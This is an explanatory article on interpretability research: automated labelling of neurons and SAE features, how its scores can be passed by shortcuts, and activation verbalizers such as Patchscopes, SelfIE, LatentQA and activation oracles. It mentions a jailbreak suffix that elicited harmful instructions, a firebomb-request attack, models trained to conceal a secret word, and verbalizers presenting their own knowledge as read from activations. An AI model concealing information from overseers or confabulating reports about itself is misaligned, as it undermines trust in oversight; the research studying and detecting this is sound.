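Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate description can get such a high score. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but be described as "the years 2000 and 2001", so that half of what the description predicts is wrong. The original test would detect this only if at least one of its five random excerpts contained "2001". If a share *p* of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. This is about 0.5% for *p* = 0.1%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score.

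In the *intervention test*, a researcher changes a neuron's activity to see whether GPT-2 uses the neuron for the concept in its description, as in the experiment that swapped Texas for California. For example, while GPT-2 processes "The year after 2023 is", the researcher replaces the neuron's activity with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, GPT-2 should answer "2001".

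Huang and colleagues ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together appeared in 27% of the descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. In each layer, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions connected them with the concept, then swapped a growing share of them, starting with the highest-ranked. For every concept except numbers, this changed GPT-2's answers about as much as swapping randomly chosen neurons.

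Neurons may be the wrong thing to describe, since the researchers found no task in which swapping a single one changed the answer. Even a perfect description of one neuron could still fail this test. But the descriptions were also part of the problem, because some groups of neurons did matter for these concepts and GPT-4's descriptions did not help find them. When the researchers instead ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched the concept in the test sentences, the swaps had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

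Many of the descriptions were also ambiguous. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to" or similar wording, and it is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Others named a general category and then a specific case, such as sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which left it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. That would make the claims precise, but people would need training to read them.

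### From neurons to SAE features

Bills and colleagues had already tried explaining directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons in a layer, instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction and had GPT-4 describe it. Then they adjusted the direction so that its activity matched the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for the directions they found this way. The layer therefore contains directions that are easy to describe, but the search selected them for that property, so the result gives no reason to think that GPT-2 uses them.

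SAEs also look for directions, but their training doesn't use descriptions. They produce even more features to label than there are neurons, up to millions for one model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the 2023 method to this scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

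Scoring the labels was much more expensive, mainly because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. An SAE feature is inactive nearly all the time, so Paulo and colleagues reasoned that a good label should above all help a reader tell whether the feature is active. In *detection*, a scoring model reads the label and a sentence, and judges whether the sentence activates the feature. For a feature that responds to Texan cities, the sentence might be "We flew to Houston." In *fuzzing*, some of the tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are on the right ones. Here, marking "Houston" would be correct and marking "flew" would be incorrect.

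The costs below are for using Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each. The last column shows how well each score agreed with people's ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Judges whether a text activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature | $676 | 0.69 |
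| Simulation | Predicts the activity at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The cheaper scores therefore agreed with people at least about as well as simulation did. They also use text where the feature is inactive, which helps catch labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and most of the team worked, gives the example of a feature active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

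SAE features scored clearly higher than neurons. The label "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Other labels were close to useless as translations. One feature's label, "various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70 and 0.57 on the same tests. Guessing would score 0.50.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer only the excerpts with the highest activity, as Bills and colleagues had, the labels were concise but often failed to cover text that activated the feature more weakly. Excerpts from the whole range of activity produced labels with better coverage, but these were sometimes too vague. An evaluation that used only the strongest excerpts would not reveal the poor coverage of the concise labels, because it would test them on the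 same kind of text that had produced them.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the text that activates them. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. For such features, they proposed *intervention scoring*, which turns the feature up while the model writes and measures whether a reader of the resulting text would find the label more likely than after reading normal output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a feature may still have a describable role even if a label based on input text scores poorly.

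### Labelling networks that have learned nothing

If the scores measure how well researchers understand what a model learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random parameters, then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing.

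In many of the comparisons, especially in the larger models, random and trained networks had similar scores. Scores were near chance only in a control condition, in which the researchers gave the trained model new random numbers for each token every time it appeared, so two occurrences of "Dallas" had different numbers.

The control suggests an explanation. In an ordinary random network, a token always starts out as the same list of numbers, and traces of that list survive through the layers. An SAE can pick up those traces and produce a feature that is active on "Dallas", and a language model will label that feature correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks did tend to respond to one or a few specific tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract things.

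The labels for the random networks can be correct. "Dallas" is an accurate label for a feature that is active on "Dallas", even in a network that has never learned anything about the city. A high score therefore shows only that some describable property of the text predicts the feature's activity, not that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a randomised network and measuring how abstract the features are.

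*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites a similar finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random baselines matched trained SAEs on interpretability scores. Intervention scoring may be a stricter test. Paulo and colleagues found that it gave clearly different results for a trained SAE and a randomly initialised one, though both were attached to a trained model.

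### Automated labelling in 2025 and 2026

Automated labelling is now routine. Neuronpedia, a public collection of features and their labels, offers an updated version of OpenAI's 2023 method on its *oai_token-act-pair* page and also has labels by newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to label features and compares it with both. One of its tests is whether another model can use the label to write new text that activates the feature, which is harder than recognising text that someone has already selected. For polysemantic neurons, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to split a description into separate meanings, group them and revise each one against the neuron's activity.

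Checking the labels is still harder than producing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score the labels. According to *DECODE* (2026), an SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but studies usually check only around a hundred by hand. There are also no known correct labels to compare against, so a bad score might be due to the SAE, the explainer or the scoring method.

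Chen found that a program could get excellent scores without reading the labels. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small use 17-token excerpts, usually centered on the token where the feature is most active, so the middle token is nearly always marked in the correct examples and rarely in the incorrect ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

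Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the site's code. Under a more cautious assumption about where the marks were, the rule was 88.0% accurate, and its lead over the language models was no longer statistically significant. The language models rarely repeated the rule's few mistakes, so they were probably not relying on the shortcut. Still, because a program can pass the test without the label, passing it is weak evidence that the label is good.

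The 2023 scores have a similar weakness. OpenAI's files list the five excerpts with the highest activity first. Chen predicted activity at every token of those five and none in the rest. This gave an average correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 that GPT-4 achieved with the descriptions. In the Texas example, predicting equal activity at every token of the first excerpt and none in the second would score 0.36.

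Chen's solution is to crop ordinary text at random points and repeat the test with the labels shuffled among features. On this text, an open simulator with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information about their features, but they leave most of the activity unpredicted, at least with this small simulator.

Even a label that predicts a feature's activity well may not distinguish it from other features. McCann examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 distinct labels, 82% shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, because we would expect different models and layers to represent the same thing. But the experts' notes described some "plural nouns" features as active in algebra and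 others in scientific writing, a difference missing from the label. McCann expects machine-written labels to be worse but did not test any.

Detection and fuzzing do not penalise such labels, since "plural nouns" can be accurate for all 101. Both methods only compare text that activates a feature with text that does not. McCann proposes choosing a second feature with similar activity and collecting text that activates only one of the two. The label should help a scoring model tell which text belongs to which feature. If "places in Texas" fits both a feature for Texan cities and one for Texan rivers, a scoring model using that label would do no better than chance. McCann has not yet run this test, which would need about 32 times as many queries as a single detection score.

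The existing scores also do little to help choose between methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that they do not reliably show significant differences between SAE designs, and Chen cites work by van der Ben and colleagues in which the labelling settings affected scores more than the SAE design did. For SAEs trained on image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another. Human evaluation has not settled the matter either. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note that studies with paid volunteers are noisy and usually test labels only on the text with the highest activity.

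Even reliable labels would give only a partial translation of what a model is doing at a given moment. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used, up to about 60 features could be active at a single token. To understand what the model represented at that token, someone would have to read the labels of all the active features and work out how they fit together.

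## Putting one model's activations into another model's prompt

A language model can also describe a whole activation at once, so people don't have to combine dozens of feature labels. A researcher can replace the model's numbers for one word of a prompt with an activation from a different text, and the model will process the inserted activation as if it belonged to the prompt. If the prompt asks for a summary or breaks off mid-sentence, the model continues in ordinary language.

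In early 2024, two groups published versions of this method that needed no training, and a third group then trained a verbalizer to do it better. All three reported that the method revealed the target model's knowledge or reasoning. But the verbalizer may infer the text's topic from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge, in which case its answer is little evidence about the target model.

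### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the procedure in a general form. To see whether an activation reveals a country's largest city, for example, a researcher would:

1. Run the target model on a text that mentions the United States and copy the activation *h* at "States" from one layer.
2. If the verbalizer is a different model, convert *h* with a function *f* that maps one model's activations onto the other's. If it is a copy of the target model, leave *h* as it is.
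3. Give the verbalizer the prompt "The largest city in x" and run it up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the verbalizer's numbers at "x" with *f(h)*.
5. Let the verbalizer finish its computation and continue the sentence.

The verbalizer isn't given the original text, so unless it guesses, it must get the country the text mentioned from the activation. But the activation may contain only the country's identity, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's remaining layers can add information. The method therefore shows what a model can infer from an activation, which may be more than the activation contains.

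Their best-known example traces how Vicuna 13B, an open model, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took the activation at the last token from successive layers and inserted each one into a prompt that listed three other names with short descriptions. Given the activations from the first two layers, the verbalizer wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". From layer 5, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales. It named Diana only from layer 6, adding the years of her birth and death and her humanitarian work. The model seems to have combined the words of the name gradually, starting from "Wales". The dates were not in the prompt, but the verbalizer could have recalled them once it recognised Diana.

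Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with probes on 12 kinds of fact, using GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. For example, it correctly named a company's chief executive 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. However, half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which gave the probes little training data. The researchers also counted Patchscopes as correct if the right answer appeared for any choice of the layer where they inserted the activation. They had kept only facts that GPT-J could already produce from an ordinary prompt, so the verbalizer, a copy of GPT-J, could produce them too.

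### SelfIE

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) use the same idea with a different prompt and a larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Their prompt is a user's message made up only of placeholders, followed by the start of a reply that promises to summarise the message. At layer 3, they replace the placeholders with the activation they want to interpret, and the model summarises it. The activation may come from a much later layer, which they suggest works because all layers use roughly the same format.

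A model that has started a sentence tends to keep going. If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might represent all of that or only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore give every word a relevancy score:

score = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words, no activation)

Suppose that, after "Mount", the probability of "Everest" is 0.90 with the activation and 0.05 without it. The score is 0.85, so the activation was responsible for the word. If the probability of "attraction" at the end of the sentence is 0.80 with the activation and 0.79 without it, the score is 0.01, and the verbalizer would probably have written the word anyway. (These numbers are invented.) The score helps filter out padding, but it can't detect every confabulation. An activation that represents Everest could also raise the probability of something false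 that people often associate with the mountain.

Chen and colleagues checked the summaries using descriptions of events in a text-based game. They asked the model about the state of an object at the end, and it had to choose between a true and a false answer. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and roughly matched a probe trained on 100 examples. They concluded that the readings were faithful. But the descriptions contained the information needed to answer, so the test showed only that activations preserve some information about the input.

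The claims about reasoning were more ambitious and had less support. One claim concerned a prompt that ended in a string of exclamation marks and got the model to give harmful instructions. SelfIE's text for early layers mentioned urgency, and its text for later layers described a user in crisis. Chen and colleagues took this to explain why the attack worked. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing the supposed sense of urgency.

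The SelfIE paper has better evidence that some descriptions reflected something the model used. The researchers adjusted one layer until SelfIE no longer described harmful objects when the model processed a request to build a firebomb. An attack using hundreds of other harmful requests then succeeded 4% of the time, down from 89%, and the model still answered 96% of a set of factual questions correctly.

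### Training a verbalizer with LatentQA

Verbalizers without training are unreliable, partly because an activation from the middle of a network differs from the word representations a model normally receives. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), for example, a small open model received activations from scientific abstracts. When asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When given the start of an abstract to continue, it picked up some of the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

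*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents LatentQA as a solution to this mismatch. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, a paper they first released in 2024, fine-tuned the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. They made each training example as follows:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", a conversation that follows it, and questions and answers about how the model will behave.
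2. The target model, Llama 3 8B, reads the instruction and a user's question, such as "What color is the sky?" The researchers record its activations at layer 15.
3. They insert these activations at the start of the verbalizer, a copy of the target model, and add the question "How will the assistant speak?"
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer to make the answer "Like a pirate" more probable.

The verbalizer could learn the shortcut of copying "pirate" from the activations at the instruction's own tokens. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes removed those activations and kept only those for the user's question, which still contain traces of the instruction because attention passes information between tokens. The full dataset had 16,732 examples covering goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt.

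In their first test, the verbalizer had to identify a famous person or character that the target model had a hidden instruction to imitate. It received only activations from the user's side of the conversation. It identified all 25 personas in an easy set and 92% in a harder set of scientists only. GPT-4, which read the whole conversation except the hidden instruction, was about 3 percentage points behind on the easy set and 19 behind on the hard one. SelfIE was more than 75 points behind on both. The verbalizer would be useful to someone who cannot see the instruction. But the instruction was part of the target model's input, so the test does not show that the verbalizer can find anything that someone reading the full input couldn't.

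The second test used six of the fact types from *Patchscopes*. The trained verbalizer averaged 70%, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for probes. The comparison with probes isn't fair, because Pan and colleagues copied the probe scores from *Patchscopes*, which tested GPT-J, while their own verbalizer read activations from Llama 3.

Pan and colleagues admit that their verbalizer may invent things, since nobody knows the correct description of an activation. They give two reasons for trusting it anyway: it could not have done so well on these tests if it were making up its answers, and it can steer the target model. To steer, they adjust the target model until the verbalizer would give a chosen answer about it. This made Llama bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in replies to unrelated questions. The steering result shows that the verbalizer connects activations with the right concepts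 at least some of the time, but not that its answers to open questions are true. The argument from test results depends on whether the tests required the verbalizer to read activations at all.

### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers convey *privileged information*, meaning facts about the target model that its input text and visible output do not reveal. If a test requires such information, a model that sees only the input text should do worse than a verbalizer with access to the activations.

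The experiments used the same six kinds of fact and two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. Each verbalizer was a copy of its target model. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that was given the input text and the question. For example, one input was "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the question was about the country's currency. An output counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

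| Fact | Llama: LatentQA | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LatentQA | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
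| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only baseline matched LatentQA on Llama and beat it on Ministral. So a verbalizer could score well on this test by reading only what the text was about from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. This removes Pan and colleagues' first reason for trusting their verbalizer.

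Most of the baseline's lead on Ministral comes from the questions about constellations, and without them the scores are 0.68 and 0.66. On Llama, LatentQA did significantly better than the baseline on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on food. Pan and colleagues, using somewhat different input texts, reported a higher average for LatentQA (0.70) than Li and colleagues did. So the activations might help a little on some questions. But the target model and the verbalizer contain largely the same factual knowledge, so even a higher score would not show which model's knowledge the answer came from.

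False claims in a question also easily misled the verbalizers. When a question about New Zealand's currency included the claim that it "must be" the shekel, the LatentQA verbalizer answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". Patchscopes' results also varied between runs. Its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors.

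### Recovering the text from the activations

A verbalizer doesn't get the input text, so without privileged information it could match the text-only baseline only if the activations preserve the relevant parts of that text. Li and colleagues tested whether they do, using a method called *input inversion*. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's layer-15 activations, using passages from a collection of 8.8 million, and then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the question from the reconstructed text.

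With the activations for every token, as in LatentQA, the reconstructed text scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. Llama averaged 0.64 when answering from that text, the same as LatentQA.

Patchscopes uses only one activation, which preserves much less. The better of two inversion models had a BLEU score of 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", keeping the year but changing the stadium. Answers based on such reconstructions scored 0.31 on average. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with many attempts per question, but only 0.10 when limited to the same layer-15 activation and a single insertion layer.

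These results show that input inversion could explain the earlier successes, but not that verbalizers work this way. A verbalizer might instead read the currency from the activation without first recovering the text, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Input inversion can also be a translation method by itself. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reconstruct a text from a single activation. A second model then answered questions using only the reconstruction. If an answer contains a wrong date, people can compare the reconstruction with the original text to see whether the error was already in the reconstruction or came from the second model. The training rewards reconstructions that preserve the general meaning, details, names and numbers.

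Zhao and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on questions about short texts. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03, SelfIE 0.12 and LatentQA 0.48, so training a verbalizer helps. Their own method scored 0.61, although more than a quarter of its reconstructions were highly repetitive. But the method is designed to recover the input, so even a perfect score would not show what the target model did with the text.

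To rule out input inversion, researchers can keep the text the same and change the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such an experiment on copies of a model that had each learned to conceal a different word. A later type of verbalizer read each copy's activations on the same text and named that copy's concealed word at 12% to 25% of positions. The verbalizer could not have inferred from the text which word to name.

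### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues did something similar with facts about invented people. Their dataset, PersonaQA, has 72 people, each with a country, food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on them. The verbalizer had no access to these texts, so it could get the facts only from the target model's activations.

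There are three versions:

- In the ordinary version, the facts fit stereotypes about the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes cricket and drinks Kashmiri chai.
- In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the facts at random. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France, likes skiing and drinks pisco sours.
- In the fantasy version, they made up both the names and the facts. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

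In the test, the target model read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer completed phrases such as "The country of origin for x". The table shows accuracy on the first two versions with Llama.

| Attribute | LatentQA: ordinary | LatentQA: shuffled | Patchscopes: ordinary | Patchscopes: shuffled | Text only: ordinary | Text only: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
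| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

LatentQA's accuracy on country fell from 0.72 in the ordinary version to 0.03 in the shuffled one. In the fantasy version, every method scored 0.00 on every attribute. The pattern was the same for Ministral, where LatentQA's accuracy on country fell from 1.00 in the ordinary version to 0.01 in the shuffled one and 0.00 in the fantasy one.

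A name can suggest a country, as Mohammad Aziz suggests Pakistan, and the text-only baseline got 36% of countries right from the names alone. It could probably have guessed more, but its long replies often did not reach an answer within 20 tokens. LatentQA's score of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that it read the country from the activations.

The verbalizer scored 0.94 on the shuffled version when Li and colleagues marked its answers against the stereotypical countries instead of the ones the target model had learned. It still placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan after the target model had read hundreds of texts that placed him in France. But 0.94 is well above the 0.72 it scored when the target model had learned the stereotypical facts. If the verbalizer had used only the name, the two scores should have been about the same, so the fine-tuning probably affected its answers in some other way.

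Patchscopes seems to do better on the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 on sport and 0.27 on board games. But Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every one of Llama's 32 layers and counted a question as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. If each guess has probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of 32 independent guesses is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², which is about 0.28 for *p* = 0.01. To check this, they had ordinary Llama answer each question 32 times without any activations. It scored 0.19 on both sport and board games, so lucky guesses could account for most of Patchscopes' apparent success.

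### Teaching the verbalizer facts that the target lacks

Li and colleagues next asked whether a verbalizer would do better if it knew more about the fantasy world. They made a larger dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The target model learned about all 200 people, while the verbalizer learned about 160 of them before its LatentQA training. The researchers then tested the verbalizer on the other 40. They also trained a probe on the target model's activations.

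A repeat of the test used ordinary Llama as the target model, which had not been trained on information about any of these people. The verbalizer now contained facts that the target model lacked.

| Attribute | LatentQA, target knows | Patchscopes, target knows | Probe, target knows | LatentQA, target does not know | Patchscopes, target does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
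| Food | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero when the target model lacked the relevant knowledge. The verbalizer they tested scored about as well as before, so they conclude that it was presenting its own knowledge as something it had found in the activations. This failure is worse than missing a fact if the goal is to learn what a model believes.

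The conclusion is too strong in one respect, because a verbalizer that had learned the names of the invented sports, but not who played them, could score well above zero. Random guessing among ten equally common answers would score 0.10, and if some answers were more common than others, always choosing the most common one could score more. Patchscopes again had many attempts at each question. Before its LatentQA training, this verbalizer could name the right sport for 97% of the people it had learned about, but its answers about ordinary Llama's activations were right only 26% of the time. Some of those answers were probably guesses from a memorised list, but all of them were confabulations, since nothing in ordinary Llama could have supported them.

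The probe's results are also hard to interpret. Its average of 0.25 was no better than LatentQA's, so the activations may have contained little about these facts. But the probe was trained on only 160 people, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and its training stopped after five iterations, so a better probe might have found more. Accuracy on country is almost uninformative in this experiment, because the target model could recall the right country for only 20% of people.

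### Missing facts or missing words

The zeros on the fantasy version are among the hardest results to interpret in Li and colleagues' paper, although they look like the clearest. The verbalizer had never seen the word "Veloria", so even if the activation represented that country perfectly, the verbalizer would have had to spell out an unfamiliar name. In the larger fantasy dataset, scores rose well above zero once the verbalizer had learned the invented words, whether or not the target model knew the facts. Missing vocabulary must explain at least part of the zeros.

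The shuffled version is better evidence because the verbalizer can certainly produce the word "France", but the fact may have been missing from the activation. To confirm that the fantasy model had learned its facts, Li and colleagues had it complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", and it got 86% of countries right. During the test, its input was only "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which didn't require it to retrieve a country. A model can store a fact in its parameters without representing it every time it processes a name.

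The same goes for Mohammad Aziz. Before fine-tuning, Llama presumably associated his name with Pakistan, and the new biographies may not have erased that association. If the activation still represented Pakistan more strongly than France, then "Pakistan" would be a faithful translation, even though the model would say "France" when asked. A probe trained on the shuffled version could have helped settle this, but Li and colleagues did not train one. Another test would be to change the target model's representation of Pakistan and see whether its own answers changed, as in the experiment that swapped Texas for California.

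*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that later verbalizers did better on a rebuilt shuffled version, naming about 14% of attributes for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. It also gives a reason to doubt that the activations contain the facts in a usable form. The paper's fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

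Scoring by exact words can also hide partial success. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* notes that a verbalizer may give the correct word a fairly high probability without writing it, or may write a close synonym. It recommends measuring both separately from whether the activation contains the concept at all. For PersonaQA, one could check whether "France" became more likely when the target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, even if the verbalizer still wrote "Pakistan".

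Li and colleagues did find one case in which information from the target model reached the verbalizer. The target model read a list of a person's shuffled attributes that ended with "Their name is". A verbalizer that had learned different facts about the same people gave part of the correct name up to 14% of the time when it read activations from the target model's last layers, though it never gave the full name. By then the target model was about to write the first name, so its next word would have revealed the same thing.

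All of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. In Pan and colleagues' test with hidden instructions, accuracy on the harder set rose from 12% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 92% for one with 8 billion, but the task required only information from the input. A larger verbalizer also has more facts stored in its own weights, which might make its guesses harder to detect.

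Using a different model as the verbalizer should make it easier to tell the two sources of knowledge apart. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, Ministral scored no more than 0.20 on any kind of fact, although they say their training may have been inadequate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) later got better results, mainly for the general meaning of a text. Precise facts remain difficult, and a model usually still reads its own activations better than another model's.

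Li and colleagues suggest building a test from questions that the target model and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target model's answer after receiving the target model's activations, it probably used information from them. The test would work best with answers that the verbalizer can already express, and with a probe or an intervention to confirm that the activations contain those answers.

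## Activation oracles: models trained to answer questions about activations

Pan and colleagues trained their LatentQA verbalizer only on questions about a model's prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a verbalizer that could answer any question about an activation, including questions very unlike those it was trained on. They called it an *activation oracle*. A researcher who suspects that a model is hiding something could copy the model's activations into the oracle and ask about them, instead of training a new probe for every suspicion.

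### Adding activations to the prompt

The oracle is a copy of the target model with some extra weights, and only these change during training. Its prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At layer 1 of the oracle, the researchers add an activation *v* to the oracle's own numbers *h* at each placeholder:

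h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, so the formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The result would be the same if *v* were (0, 2), so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. Pan and colleagues had replaced *h* instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing it at layer 1, activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

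### A million training examples

The training data combined three tasks:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answer LatentQA questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | Say whether a film review is positive, a statement is true, and so on |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came just before or after the activations |

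Context prediction needs no labelled answers, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text. In a summary of the work, Anthropic compares the task's role to that of the general text prediction that language models are first trained on. The researchers hoped that varied tasks would teach the oracle a general ability to put activations into words, as varied text teaches a language model to handle requests it has never seen.

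But context prediction also trains the oracle to do input inversion, because the task requires recovering text from activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their yes-or-no tasks by giving the oracle only a single activation in two-thirds of the examples. When the oracle has activations for the whole passage, it can answer many of the questions from recovered text.

### Finding a secret word

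The best evidence that oracles convey privileged information comes from a version of the game Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues asked each copy for its word, then gave the copy's activations to an oracle trained only on the original Gemma and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

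The oracle was right 21% of the time. The best earlier method that examined the model's internals scored 4%, even though it used a pipeline tuned for the task. The oracle also beat the best prompting-only method, which had the model continue a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is".

The oracle could not have found the word by recovering the text, because the word was not in it. It also could not have relied on its own knowledge. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that the oracle's prompt is the same for all 20 words, so without activations it could be right at most one time in 20. This result is much clearer than the PersonaQA results. The case is still artificial, because each target model's training centred on a single word, although 90% of the data was ordinary conversation.

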